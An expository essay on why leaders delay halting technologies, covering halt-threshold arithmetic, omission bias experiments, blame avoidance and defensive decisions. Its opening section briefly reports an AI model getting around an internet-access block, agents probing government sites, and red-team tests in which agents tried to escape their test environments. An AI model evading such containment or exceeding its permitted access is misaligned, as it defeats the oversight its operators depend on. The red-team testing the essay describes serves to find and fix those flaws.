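# Omission bias, blame asymmetry and the preparedness paradox in decisions to halt technology

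## What a decision to halt a technology weighs

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable AI models after one of them got around a block on internet access and sent queries to a public chatbot, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days later by the company's count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

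The stop lasted only eleven days, but it still had drawbacks. Such a decision raises the questions of who bears the losses from halting and who is responsible for not halting if the danger turns out to be real. In *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese-language article for the business outlet Yicai about an earlier pause at the same company, Liu (2026) asks whether a company will really hold back training and release for a risk that nobody has fully measured while rivals are speeding up and investors are asking about growth.

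Similar decisions come up with medicines, reactors, aircraft and software, and research on them is spread across psychology, political science, economics and public health. Much of it concerns two suspicions. One is that leaders delay costly halts because people will blame them more for acting than for doing nothing. The other is that a precaution that works looks like a waste of money afterwards, because the disaster never happened. Both are plausible, but neither predicts what a particular leader will do, since some officials risk less blame by halting.

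### Four outcomes, and what an outsider can see

A halt is a decision to stop developing, testing, releasing or running a technology, temporarily or permanently. The default is what happens if nobody decides anything. A training run already under way continues by default, so stopping it takes a decision that will be attributed to someone. If a product needs a licence before it can be sold, it stays off the market unless the regulator acts.

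Whoever decides has to do so without knowing whether a disaster is coming. That leaves two choices and two possible states of the world.

| | A disaster was coming | No disaster was coming |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | Disaster prevented, if the halt works | False alarm |
| **Continue** | Missed alarm | Nothing happens, and nobody paid for a halt |

A false alarm is a halt or warning when no disaster was coming, and a missed alarm is a failure to halt or warn when one was. Both are errors, but people find out about them in very different ways.

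A missed alarm is easy to recognise because a disaster follows, and usually an inquiry into who knew what and when. Quiet continuation is nearly as easy to recognise, because the work went on without a disaster, but that doesn't show the risk was small. A gamble with a one-in-ten chance of ruin succeeds nine times in ten. The two outcomes in the top row, a halt that worked and a false alarm, look the same to an outsider, who sees the cost of the halt and no disaster. Emilie Mazzacurati, who founded a firm that sells climate-risk data, described the position of the person who ordered the precaution in a remark reprinted in the Maclean's article *Weaponizing the paradox of prevention*: "if you do things right, it means you're never proven right".

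*A strange paradox*, an essay published by The Conversation in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, argued that the better containment works, the less people learn from it about the danger. The essay also warned against treating a lowered forecast as an admission of error. When controls reduce deaths, the forecast of deaths without controls doesn't change, but no one can check it anymore.

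This ambiguity can help the cautious as well as hurt them. An official who has raised a false alarm can claim to have prevented a disaster, and nobody can refute the claim from the outcome alone. The motive for a halt can also be unclear. Some of the online commenters in Liu's article wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a cover story for training runs that were going badly, and Liu conceded that people outside the company would struggle to tell the two apart.

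Insiders can sometimes do better, because a halt gives them time to look. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that during the September stop OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their own test environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. That is decent evidence that escape was possible, but much weaker evidence that a disaster was coming, which is what the left-hand column of the table requires.

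### The halt threshold

How likely must a disaster be to justify a halt? Suppose that continuing the work would lead to a disaster with probability p, and that the disaster would cause a loss L. A halt causes a loss C whether or not a disaster would have happened. If one would have happened, the halt prevents it with probability e, the halt's effectiveness. C and L are in the same unit and count the losses to everyone affected, so C includes the benefits people miss during the halt.

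Continuing has an expected cost (the average over many decisions of the same kind) of

p × L

Halting costs C for certain, plus the loss in those cases where a disaster was coming and the halt failed to stop it:

C + p × (1 − e) × L

So halting is cheaper when C + p × (1 − e) × L is less than p × L. Subtract p × (1 − e) × L from both sides, and what remains is C < p × e × L. Divide by e × L:

p > C / (e × L)

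The halt threshold, C / (e × L), is the probability of disaster above which a halt is worth its cost to everyone affected.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a halt causes a loss of 10, the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, and a halt works half the time. The threshold probability of disaster is then 10 / (0.5 × 1,000), which is 0.02, or 2 percent. At that probability, continuing has an expected loss of 20, and so does halting, with 10 from the halt itself and 10 from the disasters it fails to stop. At 5 percent, the expected loss is 50 from continuing and 35 from halting. At 1 percent, it is 10 from continuing and 15 from halting.

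With a threshold of 2 percent, it can be right to halt a technology even when there is a 97 percent chance that nothing was going to happen, because the loss is a hundred times the cost of the halt. Most people would call a warning with those odds a bad one.

Halts also recur. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). With the same invented numbers, a hundred halts, each made in the face of a 4 percent danger (twice the threshold), would cost 1,000 in total. Without the halts, about four disasters would have happened. The halts would prevent two of them, saving 2,000, which is double their cost. But an outsider looking back would see ninety-eight halts after which nothing happened and two after which disaster struck anyway, and none of them would look like a success.

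People arguing about a halt tend to focus on p and give e less attention than it deserves. If the halt works only one time in ten, the threshold in the example rises from 2 to 10 percent. If it works less than one time in a hundred, the threshold passes 100 percent, and even certain danger would not justify the halt. A company that stops alone while others continue the same work may be in roughly that position. Someone can therefore consistently believe that a technology is very dangerous and oppose a particular halt.

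Effectiveness also changes with time. The formula treats the choice as now or never, but a leader can usually wait for better evidence, though waiting may make a halt less effective. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) calculates the effect of delay in an epidemic. Suppose each infected person passes a disease to two others in a population with no immunity, and the intervention is delayed by one generation interval, roughly the time from one infection to the next. The delay then accounts for about 63 percent of the cases present when the intervention comes. If each person infects three others, the share is 86 percent. The same reasoning applies to any danger that grows while people deliberate, though not every technology spreads like a virus. If waiting cuts e from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold in the example doubles to 4 percent, and the new evidence has to be good enough to make up for that.

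The formula also has a weakness when L is very large, because the threshold falls toward zero and any faint worry seems to justify a halt. If the loss in the example were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 0.002 percent, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. C may be large too, since a halt can delay a medicine or give the lead to someone more careless, and including those harms raises the threshold. But people still disagree about how to act on probabilities that are tiny and poorly known, and the formula does not resolve that dispute.

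The arithmetic also does not describe what a leader weighs, because it adds up everyone's losses. A minister or chief executive bears a small and unusual share of them, and so may use a personal threshold, the probability of disaster above which halting is better for their own standing.

### Omission bias, blame asymmetry and the preparedness paradox

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from inaction as less wrong or less blameworthy than equal harm from action. Blame asymmetry is a difference between the blame a leader expects for a costly action and the blame they expect for a harmful failure to act. The preparedness paradox is the tendency of a successful precaution to look unnecessary because the harm it prevented never happened.

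Omission bias, blame asymmetry and the preparedness paradox can each delay or prevent a halt, but they are different sorts of thing. Omission bias concerns moral judgment, and people can show it even about strangers' decisions in which they have no stake. Blame asymmetry concerns a leader's incentives. A minister without omission bias still faces a blame asymmetry if voters have the bias, or if the people who lose money from a halt are better organised than the people it protects. The preparedness paradox concerns what people learn afterwards, and it requires no moral view. Someone who judges acts and omissions alike can still conclude from a quiet year that the precautions were pointless.

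Omission bias and blame asymmetry can each favour either continuing or halting a technology, so their direction has to be worked out case by case. Omission bias favours inaction, which lets work continue where that is the default but keeps a product off the market where it needs approval. Blame asymmetry gives a leader reason to halt too readily if missing a real danger ends careers and a false alarm only brings grumbling.

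The preparedness paradox can occur only in the top left cell of the table, where a disaster was coming and the halt stopped it. In the top right cell, the public is right to judge the halt unnecessary. So anyone who invokes the paradox to defend a particular halt first has to show that the danger was real, using evidence other than the absence of a disaster. People do skip this step, and without it they can use the paradox to excuse any precaution.

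### Rose's prevention paradox

The names in this area are a mess. General Omar Bradley told a congressional subcommittee in 1949 of a "preparedness paradox", by which he meant that the country needed an army whose cost might bankrupt it. Maclean's calls the modern effect the "paradox of prevention". *Mechanics of Pandemics* calls it the "prevention paradox", and holds that the only remedy is to tell people explicitly that the absence of illness is the mark of a successful intervention. (That is good advice when the danger was real. After a false alarm the absence of illness looks just the same, and the message would be untrue.)

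The term "prevention paradox" already referred to an idea from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, a paper based on a lecture he gave in 1984, he separated the question of why one person falls ill from the question of why one population has more illness than another, which his field tended to blur. From this he drew two strategies. Doctors can find and protect the people at high risk, or they can try to lower the risk of the whole population a little. The second strategy often prevents more illness, because many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few at high risk. The paradox is that a measure that does much for the population "offers little to each participating individual", as Rose put it in a passage quoted in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*.

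Another invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a million people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a disease, and 10,000 others each have a 1 in 50 chance. The large group would have 1,000 cases and the small one 200. A measure that halves everyone's risk would prevent 500 cases in the large group and 100 in the small one. Yet each member of the large group would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of benefiting, compared with 1 in 100 in the small group. Epidemiologists call the number of people who must take part for one of them to benefit the number needed to treat, which is 2,000 in the large group and 100 in the small one.

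*Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* notes that people who stand to gain so little may find the measure unrewarding, and that public support for it may be weak. This resembles the aftermath of a successful halt, which is presumably why the two ideas share a name so often. Their causes have little in common, though. The preparedness paradox comes from a mistake about the past and would vanish if everyone knew what would have happened without the precaution. Rose's paradox would remain even if all million people knew the exact figures, because each would still be putting up with the measure for a 1 in 2,000 chance of any benefit.

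## How people judge harm from acting and harm from not acting

A minister who expects more blame for halting a technology than for letting it continue is guessing how other people will judge. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether people do judge this way, mostly with short invented stories (vignettes) in which someone either does something harmful or lets the same harm happen.

### Salad dressing and a silent witness

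The best-known vignette comes from *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991), a study that presented it to 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania. John, the best player at his tennis club, has reached a tournament final against the professional Ivan Lendl. The winner gets $20,000 and the runner-up $10,000. The night before the match, John remembers before dinner that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it, which Ivan doesn't suspect. If Ivan eats the dressing, a stomach ache will probably keep him up much of the night, and John will have a chance of winning.

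In one ending, John recommended the house dressing before Ivan had chosen. In another, he talked Ivan into it after Ivan had ordered Italian. In a third, Ivan ordered the house dressing himself, and John said nothing, though he knew a warning would make Ivan switch. In all three, Ivan got the stomach ache and John won. In three more endings, Ivan won anyway. The students rated John's morality from 0 (not immoral at all) down to −100. Every student saw all the endings side by side, so they had little reason to think John was more malicious in one than in another.

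Of the 57 students, 37 (65 percent) rated John's silence as less bad than either recommendation, and only one did the reverse. In another story, a woman called Ellen sees a car accident caused by someone from her own town, and either lies to the police about it or tells them nothing. Her silence was judged less bad than the lie by 39 students (68 percent). Among students who drew a distinction, the average gap was about 28 points, though for five of them it was one point. When asked to imagine themselves on a jury, 34 students would have made John pay more for speaking than for keeping quiet.

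People may judge harmful actions more harshly because they read worse intentions into them. To test this, Spranca and colleagues wrote a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of 36 students, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same whether or not he got to speak. Ten of those 33, or about 30 percent, still thought the recommendation more immoral, compared with 65 percent in the earlier version. None thought the silence more immoral. The researchers also left out how the match ended and asked the question differently, so intention may not explain the whole drop.

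Schemers like John are a poor model for ministers, and a medical experiment in the same paper comes closer. A patient has an infection with a 20 percent chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure would prevent that, but has a 15 percent chance of causing brain damage itself. In a mirrored version the two numbers swap places. Forty-eight students rated both options from −100 to 100, taking in turn the position of a physician, a patient, and a public health official deciding for many patients. Their average ratings for the official were:

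| | 15 percent risk of brain damage | 20 percent risk of brain damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 62.1 | −38.4 |
| **Treat** | 45.6 | −68.1 |

The students took the size of the risk into account, since they rated the safer option higher whether it meant treating or doing nothing. But when the risks were equal, they rated doing nothing above treating. The gap averaged 16 points across the three positions. They favoured the more dangerous option in only 13 percent of comparisons when it meant doing nothing, and in 2 percent when it meant treating. One student who did so explained that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

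### A vaccine that can kill

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked students to imagine a flu that kills 10 of every 10,000 young children and a vaccine that prevents it completely but has side effects that kill some children. The students gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own one-year-old. A parent who cares only about the child's chance of survival should accept up to 9 deaths per 10,000, but the average answer was about 5.5. When the question was about supporting a law requiring vaccination, the average was 5.75, so deciding for a whole population made almost no difference.

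Another group, of 53 undergraduates, said how many deaths the government should tolerate in a compulsory vaccination programme, and 23 percent would tolerate none. When Ritov and Baron specified that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway, the share willing to accept the maximum rate rose from 9 to 47 percent. People seem to have objected to killing a child who would otherwise have lived.

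Missing information about who was at risk made them still more reluctant to act, but only when the risk came from acting. Some students heard that 100 of every 10,000 children were susceptible to the side effects and that no available test could identify them. The overall risk was unchanged, yet the acceptable death rate fell to about 4.4. The average didn't fall when the unidentifiable group was susceptible to the flu instead.

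These averages probably overstate the bias. The scale ran from 0 to 10 and the unbiased answer was almost at the end, so confused or careless answers would mostly pull the average down. In the same experiment, when the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so that any deaths were from the flu, students still stopped at about 7.1 on average. By that measure, roughly half of the gap between 5.5 and 9 has nothing to do with an aversion to causing a death. Ritov and Baron wrote that most people in their studies and in those of Spranca and colleagues showed no bias, but that a substantial minority is enough to influence public policy. Their claim about the majority fits the medical choices better than the tennis story.

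### Whether the distinction is a mistake

The word "bias" implies an error, which not everyone accepts. Spranca and colleagues grant that people usually have good reasons to judge omissions less harshly. Someone who fails to help may not have known that help was needed, and harmful actions tend to take more effort and a stronger intention. But they object that people still make the distinction after an experimenter has removed those differences.

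Ritov and Baron argue against the moral distinction between killing and letting die by imagining a choice between killing five people and letting ten die, all drawn at random from the same population. Everyone in the population is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act. Philosophers who defend the distinction rely on intuitions about cases, and Ritov and Baron reply that the reliability of such intuitions is what's in dispute. This won't persuade someone who believes that the right not to be killed is stronger than any right to be rescued, and no experiment can settle the matter. Predicting whom the public will blame doesn't require settling it, though.

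### Replication and the pooled estimate

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 American online participants. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to choose an analysis for the result it gives. They also changed the design so that each participant read only one ending of each story. Critics had suspected that the effect depends on seeing the versions side by side, and the public normally sees only one version of a real decision.

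Participants still judged harm by action as more immoral than harm by omission, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story (a standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average). For the damages they would award, the differences were 0.53 and 0.40. In the witness story, they were also harsher on Ellen when the police fined the innocent driver than when they fined the guilty one, although she had behaved identically. If people judge leaders that way too, a leader who lets a dangerous project continue will face less blame if, by luck, no harm follows.

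The broadest estimate comes from *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022), a meta-analysis that pooled 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 earlier articles. The overall effect was g = 0.45, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77.

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. If the ratings of acts and of omissions follow bell curves of the same width, a g of 0.45 means that a randomly chosen person who rated the act will be harsher than a randomly chosen person who rated the omission about 62 percent of the time. No difference would be 50 percent. At the ends of the interval, the figures are 54 percent and 71 percent, so the average effect could be anything from barely noticeable to fairly large.

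The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results over null ones, were mixed, though the effect persisted after most corrections. The estimate calls for more caution because the same three researchers had earlier reported a preliminary g of 0.80 in a poster, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*. The poster covered the same number of samples and articles, so the fall to 0.45 probably came from which measurements they included and how they combined them. They also estimated in the poster that 94 percent of the variation between studies was not due to chance. With results that scattered, the average is a poor guide to the effect in any one situation.

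### Why omissions get off lightly

Most of the students in the tennis experiment who judged John less harshly for staying silent than for acting said that his silence did less to cause the stomach ache. Of the 26 who gave clear answers about causation, 22 said this and thought it a good reason for their ratings. When John stays silent, Ivan's own order is another obvious cause. Spranca and colleagues consider this irrelevant because what matters is whether John's other option would have led to a different result, and it would have. In further experiments, they found that people were more lenient when the harm would have happened even if the person had been absent or had not known that he could prevent it.

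People also tend to judge an action as more wrong when it causes harm more directly. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated part of a 2002 study by Royzman and Baron. In one story, an official breaks the rules to keep a former alcoholic from getting a liver transplant, either by lowering that patient's priority score or by raising everyone else's. The outcome is the same, but people tended to judge lowering the score more wrong. The difference was about 0.46 standard deviations among both 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 American online participants, compared with 0.70 in the original. Royzman and Baron also found that omission bias was weaker when the harm was indirect. When a project stops, the people who lose a job or wait longer for a medicine are hurt as a by-product, so a halt may draw less of this sort of condemnation than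 a vaccine that kills a child.

Perceived intention is another possible explanation. In the replication, where participants saw only one ending, they judged that John and Ellen intended the harm more when they spoke than when they kept quiet, by 0.28 standard deviations for John and 0.58 for Ellen. People who read about real decisions in the news also have to guess at motives, so perceived intention probably adds to the bias outside the laboratory. It can't fully explain the bias, because the ten students who said John's intentions were the same either way still condemned him more for speaking.

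Norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986, holds that people react more strongly to abnormal events because they can easily imagine how things could have gone otherwise (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020, *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*). People expect a driver who has an accident on an unfamiliar route to feel worse than one who has it on the usual way home. They attribute more regret to an investor who loses money after switching firms than to one who loses the same amount by staying put. If doing nothing is the normal course, harm that follows an action will seem worse. In the replication of the tennis story, however, participants thought that John and Ellen would regret silence slightly more than speaking, which doesn't fit the theory neatly. Jamison and colleagues suggest that participants may have had in mind the regret of a schemer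 who wished he had done more to win.

Another explanation is that people choose omissions because they expect others to punish them less. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* describes an experiment by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban with the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split money with another. If the dictator did nothing, the result was a selfish split, even though another split would have left someone better off and nobody worse off. Dictators let this happen more often when a third person could punish them. Cox and colleagues found that the strategy works, since recipients punished a selfish choice less often when it was the status quo. But the generosity experiment in *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* found no omission effect in what people chose to do with their own money, which fits the weaker results for decisions in the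 meta-analysis.

### Paying to punish omissions

Participants who assign blame in a vignette pay nothing to do so. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, ran four experiments with 580 participants, using games in which punishment cost real money. In one version, groups of five played repeated rounds. One player could press a red button to gain 40 units, which took 120 from a victim. Two others could press green buttons to restore the victim's loss, at a cost of 40 that they shared if both pressed. If the victim's loss was not restored, a bystander could propose fines for the player who had taken the money, for those who had failed to repair the loss, or for both. The victim then accepted or rejected the proposal, and the bystander and victim paid for any punishment.

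The researchers suspected an economic reason for going easier on omissions. When someone drops litter on a beach, one person has acted and everybody nearby has failed to pick it up, so it is cheaper to punish the litterer. They therefore ran another version in which the harm required two takers and only one person who failed to repair it. It now cost less to fine the omission. The pattern hardly changed:

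| Proposed punishment after harm | One taker, two who failed to repair | Two takers, one who failed to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Only the taking | 15 percent | 11 percent |
| Only the failure to repair | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Both | 35 percent | 36 percent |
| Neither | 45 percent | 48 percent |

Participants who punished only one kind of behaviour usually punished the taking, but punishing both was most common. Of those who proposed any punishment, 78 percent fined an omission at least once, far more than the researchers had expected. A leader judged by these participants could not count on avoiding punishment by doing nothing. When asked afterwards, 51 percent thought it fairer to punish the action than the omission, 30 percent thought the two equally fair to punish, and 19 percent thought it fairer to punish the omission. The preference for punishing actions appeared mainly among those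 who thought it fairer. The experiment can't show whether their views on fairness led them to punish this way or whether they came up with those views afterwards to justify it.

### When doing nothing needs more defending

The strongest criticism of research on omission bias concerns vaccination. In the subtitle of *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) ask where the omission is and where the bias is. Jamison and colleagues report that critics consider vaccination a poor test because beliefs about risking a child's life may be too rigid for any trade-off. These critics also find it unnatural to ask people for the exact death rate at which they would change their minds, instead of asking whether they would vaccinate. The poster on the meta-analysis cites Connolly and Reb for results in which people preferred to vaccinate.

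The replication of the tennis story partly addresses this, since that story involves neither death nor probabilities. But the story is about someone plotting against a rival. The decision to halt a technology is much more like the vaccination problem, where acting causes a certain or likely harm and doing nothing risks a larger one. The evidence for omission bias is weakest in problems of that kind.

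Omission bias can also reverse after a loss. People usually attribute more regret to action than to inaction, but this tendency weakened when a loss came before the decision in experiments by Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002), which Feldman and colleagues describe. In some cases it reversed, and people attributed more regret to someone who did nothing and saw things go badly again. Norm theory accounts for this easily, because people expect a change after a loss, so inaction departs from the norm. By the same reasoning, a project's leader would find it harder to defend carrying on if the project had already had an accident than if it had had none.

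People's judgments of an omission also depend on whose job it was to act. Handfield and colleagues give the example of plants that died because nobody watered them. Everyone failed to water them, but if Bob had promised to do it, people regard his failure, and not everyone else's, as a cause of their death. An official with a legal duty to protect the public is in Bob's position. Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social roles and the moral judgement of acts and omissions*, found that a duty to protect the victim shrinks the difference in how people judge harmful acts and harmful omissions. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people showed the opposite bias, toward action, when the decision-maker held a position of responsibility. The meta-analysis also found signs that responsibility changes the size of the effect, but its conclusions about such factors were uncertain because it had so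 few studies.

### From vignettes to ministers and chief executives

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online workers, and none of the samples described here consisted of officials or executives. The people in the replication are a fair stand-in for the voters, customers and newspaper readers who will blame a leader, but a much poorer one for the leader. The pooled effect is also stronger in judgments of blame than in decisions. The experiments are therefore better evidence that ministers have reason to fear blame than that ministers have the bias themselves. Whether that fear makes leaders wait is a separate question.

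In the medical vignette, students playing a public health official gave doing nothing an advantage of 23 points, compared with 11 as physicians and 14 as patients, but the differences between the three positions were not statistically significant. The students also had no career to lose and no legal mandate, which limits what their answers show about real officials. The findings on roles, by contrast, suggest that people are less lenient about omissions by those whose job is to prevent harm. The public's omission bias may therefore be small or reversed when it judges a safety regulator. A chief executive may get more of the usual leniency for carrying on, because most people see the job as getting products out.

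Actions are also harder to tell from omissions outside a vignette. John does nothing when he keeps quiet, but a company that continues a dangerous project pays staff, buys equipment and runs tests every day, and observers may well see this as acting. If so, omission bias could favour the halt. Calling continuation the default means that the project goes on if nobody decides, but it doesn't determine how people will see that afterwards. Psychologists have evidence that people are more likely to see an act when someone physically moves, or when the harm would not have happened in that person's absence. By these criteria, people are more likely to see a company that builds a dangerous machine as having acted than a minister who fails to stop it.

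Finally, Spranca and colleagues deliberately specified that John knows about the allergy and what is in the dressing, to rule out ignorance, the ordinary excuse for an omission. A minister who didn't halt a project can usually say that the danger was unclear at the time, and may be right. Omissions therefore probably attract less blame in real life than in the laboratory, unless an inquiry later finds that the minister was warned.

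## How expected blame changes the evidence a leader wants before halting

When a leader says after a disaster that the danger was unclear, this raises the question of how probable the disaster had to look before they would have halted the technology. The halt threshold is that probability for a leader who counts everyone's losses equally. A leader who cares about their own standing weighs the decision differently, and can require a much higher probability, or a lower one.

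### The personal threshold

Let a be the blame for a halt that people later learn was needless, b the blame for a disaster after a decision not to halt, and r the credit for a halt that people later learn was right. All three use the same unit, such as points of popularity or the chance of keeping a job. Assume for now that a halt always works, and that a leader who carries on without incident gets neither blame nor credit.

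If the leader halts, there is a probability p that a disaster was coming, which earns r, and a probability 1 − p that none was, which costs a. The expected result is

p × r − (1 − p) × a

If the leader continues, the expected result is −p × b. Halting therefore suits the leader when

p × r − (1 − p) × a > −p × b

Multiply out the bracket and move every term containing p to the left, which gives p × (a + b + r) > a. Then divide:

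p > a / (a + b + r)

With a = 20, b = 100 and r = 30, this personal threshold is 20 / 150, or 13.3 percent. If omission bias halves the blame for a disaster the leader merely allowed, b falls to 50 and the threshold rises to 20 / 100, or 20 percent. These numbers are invented, including the halving. The experiments on omission bias measured differences in standard deviations, which don't convert into a share of a leader's blame.

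In the earlier example, also invented, the loss was 10 from a halt and 1,000 from the disaster, so the threshold for a halt that always works is 1 percent. When the probability of disaster is between 1 and 13.3 percent, halting is better for everyone taken together but worse for the leader who has to order it. If the leader's loss from a false alarm were 1 instead of 20, the personal threshold would be 1 / 131, or about 0.8 percent, and the leader would halt slightly too readily.

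As the possible loss grows, the halt threshold keeps falling, but the personal threshold falls only if b grows too, and there is a limit to how much blame one person can suffer. Expected blame is therefore likely to be a particularly poor guide to the largest dangers.

Suppose a leader initially believes the chance of disaster is 1 in 500. Independent warning signs then arrive, each ten times as likely to appear if a disaster is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each sign multiplies the odds of disaster by ten. The first raises the probability to about 2 percent, the second to about 17 percent and the third to about 67 percent. The first sign would justify a halt in the public interest, but a leader with a threshold of 13.3 percent would wait for the second, and one with a threshold of 20 percent would wait for the third.

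Halts don't always work. Let e be the halt's effectiveness, as before, and suppose that a leader who halts in vain gets neither credit nor blame. The personal threshold becomes a / (a + b + e × r). With the same numbers, it is 16.3 percent for a halt that works one time in ten and 16.6 percent for one that works one time in a hundred. The halt threshold is 1 percent for a halt that always works, but 10 percent and 100 percent in these two cases. So this leader waits too long to order a halt that would work, yet would order a nearly useless one at a danger of 17 percent just to have done something.

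### Avoiding blame before seeking credit

The formula is only as accurate as its inputs, and political scientists have spent decades studying what officeholders fear and hope for. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions and care less about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to real or potential losses than to gains.

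That makes r small in the formula, but even with no credit, the threshold in the example rises only from 13.3 to 16.7 percent. The balance between blame for a needless halt and blame for a disaster matters more. Negativity bias doesn't determine that balance, because both outcomes are losses.

Weaver's list of strategies may be more useful here than his claim about motives. It includes keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, "passing the buck", and jumping on the bandwagon. A leader who keeps the question of halting off the agenda never has to compare a probability with a threshold, and work continues if that is the default.

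The political scientist Christopher Hood sorted such tactics into three groups in *The Blame Game* (2011). Officeholders can try to change how people see a harm, by making excuses or changing the subject. They can change who is formally responsible, usually by delegating. Or they can change what they do, for example by following a protocol to the letter or dropping an activity that attracts complaints. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) adopted Hood's terms "blame makers" and "blame takers" when they distinguished what officeholders do in anticipation of blame from what they do once it has arrived.

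Leaders can protect themselves against expected blame by waiting for more evidence before a halt or by commissioning an expert review. This motive is hard to detect because a review may be what a careful leader should order. A review is worth some delay if it could change the decision, but one that nobody expects to change anything mostly gives the leader someone to share the blame with.

Leaders may also misjudge how much blame they will face. Much of the literature assumes that cutting welfare benefits is electorally dangerous, but Wenzelburger (2014) noted in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* that recent studies had found no systematic punishment of governments for such cuts. The personal threshold depends on the a, b and r that the leader expects, so a minister who overestimates the anger a halt would cause will wait too long, even if voters would have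 forgiven it.

### What managers admit to

The best figures on self-protective decisions come from an anonymous survey of 950 managers in a large German public administration, reported by Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) in *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"). They called a decision defensive when a manager thinks one option is best for the organisation but deliberately picks another as protection against negative consequences. They asked the managers how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had "a defensive component".

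On average, the managers reported that 2.5 of their ten decisions were defensive. Eighty percent reported at least one, and 17 percent said that at least half were defensive. The pattern held at all six levels of the hierarchy.

Artinger and colleagues consider these figures conservative, because people underreport embarrassing behaviour even when promised anonymity. But the figures may also be too high. The question began by stating that decisions in organisations are "frequently" defensive, which makes defensive decisions easier to admit and perhaps easier to exaggerate. The phrase "a defensive component" is also looser than the definition of a defensive decision, since a manager can choose the best option and still copy in a superior for protection.

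The sample wasn't random either. Managers passed the invitation down from level to level, and some didn't forward it. The researchers estimate that it reached between 1,500 and 2,700 of about 20,000 managers, so between a third and two thirds of those who received it replied.

Of the 298 usable examples managers gave of protecting themselves, 35 percent were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates and 19 percent about giving in to pressure from above. One manager was fairly sure that keeping a senior colleague would damage the team, but kept that person anyway to avoid a confrontation. Sixteen months later, some services had stalled and staff were leaving. The case resembles a missed alarm, in that the manager did not act and harm followed, but the manager feared an unpleasant few weeks and did not mention public blame.

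Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their team treated errors as something to learn from instead of first looking for the person responsible. The correlation was moderate, at −0.31. Managers who spoke up more to their superiors also reported slightly fewer, with a correlation of −0.15. Together, all the factors the researchers measured accounted for only 13 percent of the variation between managers.

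About a third of the managers said that elected local politicians directly influenced their work, and these managers were no more defensive than the others. But 14 percent of the causes that managers suggested involved politics. Artinger and colleagues suspect that some managers were using politics as a scapegoat, which would itself be a blame strategy. The finding doesn't contradict Weaver, who wrote about politicians, not the officials under them.

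The survey can't show that a blaming culture causes defensive decisions. In a later study that came closer, Artinger (2025, *Coping with Uncertainty*) gave scenarios to 315 managers. They made more defensive choices when they felt unsafe admitting mistakes and also had a leader who lacked openness and humility. Either a safe team or an open leader was enough to remove most of that increase. UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025) cautions that the hypotheses seem to concern correlation, although the abstract uses causal language. Answers to scenarios are also a weak guide to what the managers would do on a real project.

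A defensive decision can mean doing more or doing less. In a 2005 survey that Artinger and colleagues cite, 93 percent of American doctors admitted to some defensive practice, such as ordering unnecessary scans, antibiotics or surgery. *Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, describes officials who, for fear of personal loss, do nothing or choose something other than what the public interest requires. People seem to choose whatever they will find easiest to defend, which depends on their job.

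### Two delays that ended in disaster

None of these surveys captures a leader deciding in an emergency, but the inquiries and retrospectives that follow disasters examine such decisions. Two of the most studied delays are the failure to evacuate Armero, Colombia, in 1985 and the failure to stop pumping from neighbouring oil platforms when Piper Alpha caught fire in 1988. Evacuating a town isn't a halt to a technology, but officials face the same choice between a certain loss now and a possible disaster later.

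People study these cases because they ended badly, which limits what the cases can prove. If officials waited in a hundred similar crises and ninety-five passed quietly, investigators would write about the other five, and waiting would look reckless in every one. The two cases also leave out people who feared blame just as much but acted in time. They can show that people who had been warned waited, and what reasons they or the investigators gave, but not how often fear of blame causes delay, or even whether Armero's officials would have acted without it.

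People's accounts after a disaster aren't neutral evidence of motive either. "I didn't know" is a much better excuse than "I was afraid of looking foolish", so witnesses have a reason to understate the fear. Investigators know the outcome, so they may read the warnings as clearer than they were.

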